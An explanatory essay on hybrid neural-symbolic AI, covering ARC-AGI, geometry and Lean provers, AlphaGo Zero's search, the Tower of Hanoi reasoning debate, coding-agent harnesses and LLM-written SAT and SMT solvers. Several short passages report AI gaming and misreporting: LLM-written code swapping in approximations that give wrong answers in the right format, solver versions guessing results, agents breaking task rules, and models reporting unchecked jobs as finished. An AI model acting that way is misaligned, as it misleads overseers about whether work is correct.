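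AlexNot, a symbolic program, was for a while competitive with small, cheaply trained networks on these puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it reached 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 17% for a network with 75 million weights and 22% for eight such networks together. But Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than AlexNot and NVARC reached together, so the lead of trained systems doesn't come only from enormous models and internet text.

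ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup that carried its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard setup, 81.2%. Case and Danger have so far published only a sketch of how AlexNot could play such games.

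### What people built in

HAGeo and AlexNot both depend on building blocks that people chose for the task. HAGeo uses a few hand-written heuristics based on the points olympiad contestants like to add, and its engine contains a fixed list of geometric rules. Such a list can limit a trained system too. AlphaGeometry2 failed on two IMO problems that people solve with techniques such as inversion (a way of turning circles into lines), which its engine doesn't have. Its models could in theory find a way around this, but the proofs would be longer and need more extra points.

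Someone also has to translate each problem into the program's own language. Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o, an LLM, for this, but it produced usable translations of fewer than 20% of the problems they had collected. They corrected others by hand and left out those that their language couldn't express. HAGeo's score therefore covers proving theorems but not reading the questions. Even AlphaGeometry2's richer language can't express 12% of IMO geometry problems, including those with inequalities or solid shapes. LLMs have no such limit on what they can discuss, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that can't be stated in HAGeo's language of points, lines and circles.

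To be fair to every solver, ARC-AGI's designers had limited the test to concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and whether two things are the same. Case and Danger could write pattern-matchers for that short list. Cyc's staff had no such list for everyday life, and they were still adding to their own after decades.

Both tests also make it easy to check a candidate solution. A geometry program can stop once it deduces the statement it was asked to prove. AlexNot can instantly compare each candidate with the examples, although a rule that fits them all may still be wrong for the next grid. Even ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* warns that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. That warning applies equally to trained models' high scores and AlexNot's low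 one.

AlexNot's approach extends somewhat beyond puzzles. A second version searches for equations instead of grid rules, and it rediscovered equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. Case and Danger think symbolic reasoning could make AI cheaper and easier to verify, but they favour combining it with neural networks over returning to purely symbolic methods.

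## Systems that combine learning with rules

Like Case and Danger, many others favour combining learning with rules. Papers on neurosymbolic AI began to multiply around 2021, according to a count by Brandon Colelough of the University of Maryland, reported in Scientific American. A trained network is good at guessing what to try, and rules can work out exactly what a guess leads to, or reject it. Hybrids differ a great deal in which part determines the final answer, and this affects how far people can trust it.

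### A network that guides a search

Nobody could write a good evaluation function for the board game Go by hand, so DeepMind trained a neural network to evaluate positions. In AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2017, the network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, which is a rough guess at how promising the move is. It also gives the position a value between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win.

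Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree, always taking the one with the highest score.
2. When it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated, it runs the network on that position once.
3. It passes the resulting value back up the branch and updates the average value, Q, of each move along the way.
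4. After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The score in step 1 is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. If c = 1 and N = 100, a move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.4 and 80 tries scores about 0.15. A move with Q = 0.05, P = 0.1 and 4 tries scores 0.25, so the search tries it next, although its average, Q, is lower. A move with P = 0.001 and no tries scores 0.01, so the search skips it. Go has so many legal moves that the program can look far ahead only by ignoring most of them.

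AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself, starting from random moves. After each game, training shifted the network's probabilities towards the moves the search had favoured, and its predictions of the result towards the actual result. The improved network made the next searches better. The strongest version played 29 million games in 40 days.

Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, letting it simply play its most probable move. It had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program. The network alone was no weakling, since the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 was rated 3,144. But by the formula used earlier for Stockfish, a gap of 2,130 points means that it would take about one game in 200,000 from the full program. (Nobody played that many games. The ratings come from matches against opponents of intermediate strength.)

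Search contributed even more than this large gap suggests, because the network had learned by imitating searches. Search also does poorly with a weak evaluation. DeepMind's 2016 paper on the original AlphaGo rated Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, at about 1,900, and even that program used some simple learned patterns.

### A model that proposes proofs and a checker that judges them

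AlphaGo Zero can still choose a bad move, because the network's values are only estimates. Mathematical proofs, by contrast, can be checked exactly. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, does this with a small hand-written program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved.

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The numbers are 2k + 1 and 2m + 1, and the proof has to supply a whole number r such that

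(2k + 1) + (2m + 1) = 2r

A model might propose r = k + m. The two sides then differ by 2, so Lean returns an error. If the model next proposes r = k + m + 1, the sides agree and nothing remains to prove. The wrong guess takes a little time to check, but it can't end up in the finished proof because Lean rejects it.

DeepMind's AlphaProof works this way, using a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's in which each move is a line of proof. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described its training in *Nature* in 2025. An LLM translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them. Every proof that Lean accepted became training material. Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslation is usually still a valid problem that AlphaProof can practice on.

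People translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand, because a mistranslation would invalidate the solution. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved completely. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof spent much of that time generating variations on the hardest problems and training on them.

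### An LLM that writes and runs code

The third design gives the model more freedom. An LLM reads a request in ordinary language and writes a program. An interpreter runs it and returns the output or an error message, which the model can use to answer or try again.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle suits this design. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, a program can move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the n − 1 disks onto it. It handles each smaller stack in the same way. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, but the program is a few lines long for any number of disks.

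The interpreter carries out those lines exactly, but it doesn't check whether they answer the question. The weak point is the translation from language to symbols, as it was when Duan and colleagues had GPT-4o translate geometry problems. Scientific American describes an earlier case in which Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's logical language. The result looked right at first, but it stated that the date was touching the object.

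Coding agents are LLMs set up to carry out long programming jobs by repeatedly writing and running code. Engineers call the software around the model a harness. According to The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*, a harness includes the agent's tools, memory, tests and permissions, and a well-designed one cycles through planning a change, making it in an isolated environment, and checking the result before accepting it.

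### Why networks might need rules

Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks need symbolic parts because they generalise poorly beyond their training. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* discusses a network that learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, such as 1010 and 0110. Given 1111, a person who has seen the examples would answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. A separate set of weights controls each output digit, so what the network learns about copying the other three digits doesn't carry over to the last one. The last digit was 0 in every example, so training pushed its weights towards producing 0 whatever the input was. A program with the rule "output = input" works for every number because the rule contains a variable that can stand for any of them.

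This failure depends on the network's design. LLMs apply the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying in one place carries over to others. Marcus's general worry still applies, because a model can learn a shortcut that works on every case tested so far. Marcus warns in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that success with four disks can persuade people that a model has learned a general solution when it hasn't. He concludes that LLMs are "no substitute for good well-specified conventional algorithms".

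Rules can also reduce the need for data. Jiayuan Mao, who did her doctorate at MIT, told *Nature* that a pure network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions such as whether one object is behind another. Her hybrid uses a network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to work out how they relate. It needed a tenth as many examples to reach the same accuracy, and it reached 92% with a hundredth as many.

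*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls hybrids the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, especially where people need explanations and trustworthy results. Opponents have softened a little. LeCun had called such approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn, but in January 2026 he joined a company that Marcus describes as sounding neurosymbolic in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*. This move is weak evidence about how to build AI, however.

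### Apple's Tower of Hanoi test

The best-known evidence for Marcus's view is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer. The models had to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without running any code, and a simulator checked the moves. Each model had 25 attempts at each number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail badly at seven or eight, and accuracy then fell to around zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The models also wrote less working as they approached the sizes where they failed, although they were well below their length limit.

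A reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) spread widely. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Marcus dismisses the piece as an error-ridden joke, but it made one clearly correct objection, that some of the puzzles the models failed were impossible. Apple had also tested the models on a river-crossing puzzle, and under its rules a three-person boat can't carry six or more pairs across. Apple dropped the impossible puzzles from a later version of its paper.

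Lawsen's main objection, that long solutions run into output limits, doesn't explain the results well. By his own estimate, the models had room for 12 disks or more. He suggests that they stopped before reaching the limit, and they do sometimes write that they will cut a list short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. If a model had only cut its list short, the moves it did list would have been correct. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at around eight disks. On river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, however, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

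#### Small errors can look like a collapse

Small errors that add up over many moves are a less dramatic explanation for the Hanoi failures. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would solve seven disks (127 moves) in 28% of attempts, eight disks in 8% and ten disks (1,023 moves) in about 0.003%. Its success rate drops sharply even though its accuracy per move stays the same, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

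*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It relabels ten disks at random, so that a model can't recite a memorised solution, and asks for the first part of the move list. Accuracy falls with the number of moves as it would if small errors were accumulating. Shojaee and colleagues had argued against one version of this idea, because a model kept failing even when they made it always choose its most probable next word. But that removes only the randomness in choosing words, and the model's calculations can still contain errors. A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, though. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

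If small errors are the trouble, voting should help, and it does. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a separate LLM call for each move and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the right move is

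1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would give about a one-in-three chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of four would give about a 99% chance. Fairly small LLMs were enough for this, but people had divided the task into steps and an ordinary program counted the votes. The result weakens the claim that LLMs can't carry out long procedures, but it also suggests that they need some conventional software around them to do so reliably.

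Lawsen's most useful experiment supports the same conclusion. He asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks instead of a list of moves, and all the models he tried did very well, though he ran few trials. Apple replied that using tools is no evidence of how a model reasons. That objection hardly matters for hybrids, since an LLM that writes a correct program and an interpreter that runs it solve the puzzle together.

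More recent models haven't settled the dispute. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and still reports a sharp collapse on Hanoi. But *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best LLMs now compete with leading symbolic programs at planning. Hanoi with many disks mostly tests accuracy over a long, repetitive procedure, so a model could do badly at it and still plan well.

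### The same puzzle for robots

In *The Price Is Not Right* (2026), Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University compared a hybrid system with a trained network on a simulated version of the Tower of Hanoi, using numbered blocks for disks and three areas of a table for pegs. The network was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm.

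The hybrid learns from demonstrations which moves are possible and what each move changes. A conventional planning program then finds a sequence of moves that reaches the goal, and small trained networks carry out each move. One version of the vision-language-action model (VLA) received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while another received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

| | Hybrid | VLA alone | VLA given the correct plan |
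|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training energy (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |

The hybrid also trained on less data, with only 50 demonstrations of simple stacking. The VLA trained on 300 longer demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. Neither system had trained on four blocks. Marcus says the study very much vindicates Apple's paper.

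The success rates for single moves suggest that, with three blocks, the VLA struggled mainly to carry out moves rather than to plan them. That puzzle takes seven moves. If the VLA had an 87% chance of succeeding at each, it would finish 38% of games (0.87⁷) even with perfect planning, close to the 34% it managed. The same calculation gives 93% for the hybrid. Duggan and colleagues also write that most of the VLA's failures came from clumsy movements, such as missing the target position, and not from getting the order of the moves wrong.

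The version given the correct plan was also a hybrid, since it combined a trained network with a plan from outside, but it did worse than the network alone. A correct plan doesn't help a robot that can't carry it out, so much of the winning system's advantage must come from its low-level skills, which used the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the gripper.

The four-block result is better evidence of poor generalisation. Both VLAs tended to move the first block to the right-hand area, as in the three-block game they had trained on, although the correct move with four blocks was to the middle. The VLA with the plan did so even though this contradicted its instructions.

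There are other reasons for caution. The hybrid is the same laboratory's method, from *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), and unlike the VLA, it received labels linking the demonstrations. Duggan and colleagues tested only one VLA. They also asked GPT-5 to plan from pictures, and 84% of its plans were the best possible, but they didn't run those plans on the hybrid's controllers. If the controllers had worked as well as before, the combination would have solved roughly 80% of the three-block games (0.84 × 0.95), far more than the VLA. The study shows that separating planning from movement can help a robot a great deal, but leaves open whether the planner has to be symbolic.

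*Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, from a real robot with four disks. Existing large robot models succeeded only when their training data included the solution. Xu and colleagues' system learned from short stretches of unplanned play. It grouped camera images into a limited set of states, according to which ones its controller could reliably reach, and learned which state would follow from each action. A standard search then found the shortest route to the goal, and the robot succeeded every time. The system learned its own symbols, and people wrote only the search. This kind of hybrid is much more promising because it avoids Cyc's problem of needing people to write the symbols.

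Hand-written constraints can also take little effort to write when there are few possible actions. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that models with 4 to 27 billion weights beat larger ones when rules prevented them from choosing impossible actions. Marcus accepts that the Tufts system is purpose-built, and writes that he wants a general one that can work out what each situation requires.

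### Olympiad gold without a checker

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, without translation or a formal checker. These results count against a forecast Marcus (2024) made three days after DeepMind announced AlphaProof's silver medal. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, he predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out".

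This result is the best evidence against the claim that reliable reasoning requires symbolic parts. A year earlier, a system built around Lean scored lower, needed human translators, and took up to three days.

The reply has limits. People still had to grade the proofs, which is practical when there are only six problems. Neither company has fully explained how it trained its model, and the training probably included some automatic checking of answers. Formal systems had also improved. Harmonic's Aristotle solved five of the six problems that summer, with proofs verified in Lean, so using a checker was not a disadvantage even though gold no longer required one.

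### The checked proofs of 2026

Proof checkers matter more when a proof is too long for anyone to grade. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed the human proof in the 1990s. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the formal version in 11 days. In October, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff wrote the formal version in 24 days.

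Trained models clearly did most of the formalising that had held people back. Georges Gonthier and colleagues had spent six years, until 2012, formalising one part of the classification of finite simple groups, whose printed proof takes up 255 pages. At that pace, their team would have needed about 350 years for all 15,000 pages. This comparison is crude, because they also had to build the libraries they worked from. Proof checkers had existed for decades before trained models became good enough to write formal proofs for them.

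But the agents' output would be much less useful without a checker. Nobody was going to read a machine's version of a 15,000-page argument closely enough to rule out a mistake. The project found errors, mostly minor, in the published human proofs that even expert readers had missed. With Lean, people only need to trust the kernel and read the final statement and its definitions to check that the theorem is the one they meant. The kernel also doesn't have to grow as mathematics grows, so Sutton's objection to hand-written parts doesn't apply to it.

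Both theorems already had human proofs, so these projects are better evidence that models can translate and repair arguments than that models can discover them. The projects fit Marcus's preference for hybrid systems quite well, but not his low opinion of what LLMs would contribute.

### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, which included the harness but not the model. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) reports that the code had more than 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files, and cites an estimate by researchers in Abu Dhabi and London that 98.4% of it is infrastructure around a simple loop. In that loop, the model outputs a request, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

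In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a file in Claude Code with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He calls this classical symbolic AI and concludes that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. He also counts Python interpreters as symbolic AI, since running code manipulates symbols exactly.

Many programmers find this absurd because nearly all software, including a washing machine's, consists of if-then branches, and no one calls that symbolic AI. One commenter in the thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* remarked that if giving an LLM Python counts as a win for Marcus, AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

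The accusation that Marcus has changed his position is partly unfair. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning should be one tool among many, and in 2022 he called for hybrids and rejected using symbols alone. But Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, points out that an expert system's rules held a specialist's knowledge, while a harness manages permissions, tools and memory and leaves knowledge of the subject to the model. XCON's rules were about disk drives, whereas Claude Code's harness could run the same loop for a payroll program or a game.

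Some of what harnesses do is still recognisably AI. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a survey by Rombaut of thirteen coding agents, most of which combine several basic loops, such as generating, testing and repairing code, or searching a tree of alternatives. Testing and search can both work without learning, so Claude Code is a hybrid by the definition used here. But so is almost any useful product built on an LLM, and the label doesn't establish why the product works. The number of lines of code doesn't establish that either, because a model's weights take up none.

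According to an Infobae column, Marcus also told an interviewer in November 2026 that everybody now surrounds models with conventional programming but nobody wants to admit it. However, the industry has openly called this work "harness engineering" since February, according to the same column.

### Removing one part at a time

A better way to assign credit is to run the whole system, then run it again with each of its two parts in turn replaced by the simplest thing that could do the same job. Stockfish's developers did this when they replaced the evaluation and kept the search.

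Replacing a part of a system is more informative than deleting it. AlphaGeometry's model looked essential when Trinh and colleagues deleted it, but Duan and colleagues later matched the full system's score by adding random points to a different engine.

Some evidence of this kind comes from coding agents. Researchers at Princeton and Stanford wrote mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that does little more than pass the model's commands to a computer and return the output. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software problems, GPT-4o from 2024 solved about 22% with this harness, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 solved about 74%. Anthropic reported about 81% for Opus 4.5 with its own setup. Changing the model thus raised the score by some 50 points and changing the harness raised it by about 7, though the two setups may have differed in other ways too. This counts against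 Marcus's claim that the symbolic part is what makes such agents good.

The harness contributes more on other tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, needed a better setup than the standard one to reach a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Infobae's columnist recalls that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose track of its task or report a job as finished without checking it, and that rules outside the model corrected these faults. Such rules may stop being useful as models improve, so they have to be tested again with each new model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes such tests easier by sorting the source files of five coding agents into components, so researchers can link a change in an agent's quality to a particular part of its harness.

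Removing one part of a system won't always show how much that part contributed. If a system needs both a good guess and an exact check, removing either one can bring its score to zero, so each appears responsible for the whole score. A part may also have contributed during training, as search did for AlphaGo Zero's network, and removing it afterwards doesn't measure that contribution.

The score may be the wrong way to measure what a checker like Lean contributes. Without Lean, a strong model might write nearly as many correct proofs, but someone would have to work out which ones were correct.

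## Trained models that write programs which do not learn

In the hybrids described so far, the trained model runs as part of the system. A coding agent can instead write a program that runs on an ordinary processor without a neural network. The best-studied examples are SAT solvers. Since 2025, LLMs have helped write several of the strongest ones.

### Propose, test, check, keep

The methods differ in detail, but most of them repeat a loop like this:

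1. An LLM reads the current solver and its past results, and proposes a change.
2. It edits the code.
3. The new version runs on a set of sample formulas, with a time limit for each.
4. Separate programs check its answers.
5. If the answers are correct and the score has improved, the new version replaces the old one.

This is evolutionary search, except that the LLM makes informed changes instead of random ones.

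Step 4 makes the code usable even if nobody trusts it. If a solver reports that a formula has a solution, it must supply the values, and a checker puts them into every clause. If it reports that there is no solution, it must write out a proof, and a small, mathematically verified checker goes through every step. SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires such proofs from everyone in the main track. An LLM-written solver that answered "no solution" to everything would often be right, but it would score nothing without proofs.

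Most software has only tests to check it, and a program can pass tests without working correctly. Green and colleagues cite earlier work in which LLM-written programs replaced a complete search with a rough approximation and gave wrong answers in the right format. A proof checker would have rejected those answers. But it checks only the answers, and untrusted code can still crash or damage files, so it makes sense to run such code in isolation.

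### Improving solvers that people wrote

The early systems started from human-written solvers. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave the LLM fairly little freedom. They built a simple solver with seven functions that the LLM could replace, such as the one that decides when to give up on the current guesses and start again. The LLM had 50 attempts to improve these functions for each of 11 sets of problems.

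The new functions improved the solver's score by about 40%. On 8 of the 11 problem sets, the improved solver also beat two leading solvers, Kissat and CaDiCaL, even after software had tuned their settings for the same problems. On one set of puzzles, tuned Kissat easily beat it. The tuning had mainly switched off two simplification steps, and none of the LLM's seven functions could do that.

AE-Kissat-MAB, a solver that Hang Ding and colleagues developed by using an LLM to help evolve a population of variants of Kissat, won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 327 of the 400 formulas, while the runner-up, a version of Kissat from its original developers, solved 321. The whole lead came from formulas that have a solution, of which AE-Kissat-MAB solved 173 and Kissat 163. AE-Kissat-MAB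 solved slightly fewer of the formulas with no solution, 154 to Kissat's 158.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let LLMs change a whole solver. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition and ran for 70 cycles. In each cycle, one Claude model planned the changes and another edited the code. A new version first had to compile and handle 115 easy formulas, then give correct, checked answers on a larger set. If it passed, it ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes. Eleven versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the correctness checks and nine were much slower than before.

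SATLUTION had used only the 2024 formulas, but its three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 ones. On the same machines, the official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. An LLM had helped to optimise the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, although Yu and colleagues describe their result as beating human-designed winners. The runner-up is therefore a better comparison with human work, and SATLUTION's best version solved 16 more formulas than it did.

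SATLUTION also needed human guidance. In an early trial without the researchers' written rules, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 produced much slower solvers. Some versions stopped early and guessed that a formula had a solution. The researchers also kept the competition's scoring formula from the agents for the first 33 cycles, so that the agents would improve the solver in general and not look for tricks to raise the score.

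### A new solver for each kind of problem

A general-purpose solver has to handle formulas from chip designs, timetables and mathematical puzzles. In September 2026, Green and colleagues reported an experiment in which agents instead wrote a solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, where a family is a group from the same source, such as one type of scheduling problem.

For each family, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol received 80% of the formulas. A separate server tested its solvers on the other 20%, which the agent never saw. The agent was told to work out what problem the formulas represented, solve that problem directly, and answer "unknown" if a formula didn't fit. It had two hours of working time and could submit up to ten versions. It could compare its work with existing solvers but couldn't include them. Green and colleagues ran three agents per family, one for each of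 three proof formats. On average, a run cost $37 and took an hour and a half.

#### Counting rooks

One family of formulas encodes the question of whether n + 1 rooks can stand on an n × n chessboard with no two in the same row. A person can see that they can't, but a general solver receives only a long list of clauses about squares, plus many extra variables used only to count the rooks.

Let x be 1 for a square with a rook and 0 for an empty one. The clauses for row r then amount to

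xᵣ₁ + xᵣ₂ + … + xᵣₙ ≤ 1

Adding up all n rows shows that the board holds at most n rooks, but the formula requires n + 1, a contradiction. This is the pigeonhole problem again, with rooks as pigeons and rows as holes, so a solver that relies on resolution can get stuck on it.

The agents' solvers identify the chessboard from the pattern of clauses and write a proof based on counting. Green and colleagues compared each family's specialists with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the training formulas. On the rook problems, that winner solved none of the six held-out formulas within the ten-minute limit, while all three specialists solved all six. The reported scores imply that the fastest specialist took about a tenth of a second per formula, although checking its proofs brought the total to nearly three minutes. Another took about two seconds but wrote proofs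 that were easier to check, for a total of about 80 seconds.

These solvers can only prove that a placement is impossible, so they can't place rooks on a board that has room for them.

#### Results on the other families

The best of the three specialists beat the past winner on 121 of the 189 families (64%). Its score was 12 times better on average, or 5 times better if the time spent checking proofs counts too. A few families show how much the results varied:

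| Family | Held-out formulas | Solved by past winner | Solved by best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Choosing values that avoid forbidden pairs | 24 | 4 | 17 |
| A two-stage pigeonhole problem | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Rubik's Cube | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits from the "agile" collection | 520 | 499 | 341 |

An unsolved formula counts as 20 minutes, so the "12 times" figure reflects both greater speed and more problems solved. It also comes from the best of three runs, which together cost about $110. A single $37 run improved the score by a factor of 4.4 on average.

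Leaving out the checking time can also mislead. On one family, a specialist scored 917 times better than the past winner when checking time was excluded, but 3.6 times worse when it was included. The specialist wrote its proofs quickly, but they took very long to check.

The worst failure came from a graph-colouring family in which one formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. By chance, that formula was in the held-out set, and the agent had seen nothing like it. The specialist's score was about 10,000 times worse than the past winner's, but would have been 14 times better without that formula.

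Incorrect answers were rare. When Green and colleagues ran the specialists on each other's families, the checkers rejected answers in seven pairings of solver and family. Six of those rejections came from a bug in an existing proof-checking tool. The seventh was a real error by a solver that could lose a minus sign when reading a very long line. An audit also found that agents had broken the rules in 7 of the 567 runs, which Green and colleagues repeated.

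#### In real software

Writing a specialist program usually saves time overall only when there are many formulas to solve. In simulations, it became the best choice for most families only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas.

Green and colleagues also put specialists into five existing software tools. In the two that compare circuit designs, the specialists beat the built-in methods on new circuits, even with proof checking, though in one tool they could handle only half of the new cases. They were slower than the built-in solvers at checking C and Rust programs. In Conda, which works out which software packages are compatible, the specialist sometimes beat the older solver but was about 19 times slower than the newer one, a custom solver built for package dependencies. Large gains on isolated formulas therefore don't always make the whole tool faster.

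#### Who won in 2026?

Green and colleagues write that an early version of their work, a general-purpose solver assembled from more than a hundred specialized solvers, won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. But SAtRes names Satsuma combined with Kissat as the main track's winner.

The two statements are almost certainly about different rankings. In 2025 the competition ranked main-track solvers separately on all formulas, on those with a solution ("SAT") and on those without one ("UNSAT"). Satsuma with Kissat won the overall ranking in 2026, and Green and colleagues also list it as the overall winner. Their own victory was therefore probably in the ranking for formulas with a solution.

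Their solver may have come first among all entrants or only among the AI-generated ones, because the SAT Competition's rules give AI-generated solvers their own subcategory in each track. Familiar problems may also have helped. More than half of the main-track formulas in 2025 were older submissions, and if 2026 was similar, many formulas would have come from families that a collection of specialist solvers had already been developed on.

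### An SMT solver with no human-written code

In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an agent build a more complicated kind of solver, called an SMT solver, and wrote none of the code themselves. SMT solvers extend SAT to statements about things such as numbers or, in this case, equality and functions. For example, if x = y, the solver can deduce that f(x) = f(y) without any information about what f does.

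The agent, Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, started from a published paper that describes a standard algorithm. The first version of its program couldn't handle "and" or "or". The agent fixed the program's bugs once it had an example of a wrong answer, and it wrote a tool that generated random formulas and compared the program's answers with an established solver's.

The agent also found a shortcut for one difficult type of problem. Suppose that either a = b and b = c, or a = d and d = c. Both cases give a = c. A standard solver may miss this and try the cases separately, so a chain of n such choices can take 2ⁿ attempts. Janota and Olšák described the pattern to the agent and asked for a way to avoid this. The agent added a step that works out what follows from each alternative and keeps the conclusions they share. The solver then handled these problems instantly.

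On a standard collection of problems, the finished program solved 7,468, while two leading solvers, z3 and cvc5, solved 7,500 and 7,494. But the problems came from only one branch of SMT, and the program passes the true-or-false part of the reasoning to CaDiCaL, which people wrote.

Its main failure was in writing proofs. When a formula has no solution, the program is supposed to produce a proof that Lean can check, but Lean accepted only 285 of 4,169, or about 7%. Many attempts ran into Lean's time and memory limits, and Janota and Olšák found no incorrect proofs. Still, the agent often couldn't work out which steps Lean needed, and for one type of problem the researchers had to write an example proof themselves. Most of the program's "no solution" answers therefore depend on testing, so users have to trust its code in a way that they don't have to trust the rook solver's.

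### Is this progress without learning?

By the earlier strict test, most of these solvers count as learning systems, even though they contain no neural network. An automatic procedure kept parts of them because those parts did well on sample formulas, and the solvers now use them on new formulas. Sun and colleagues warn that some numbers in their LLM-written functions have no explanation other than that the model produced them. SATLUTION's solvers also adapt while they run, trying several strategies and favouring those that have worked best so far.

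The fitted parts affect whether a solver finishes and how quickly, but not whether a checked answer is right. A spam filter can misjudge a message unlike its training data. The rook solver was also built from examples, but it checks that a new formula has the expected structure and then uses an argument that works for a board of any size. If the structure is different, it returns "unknown".

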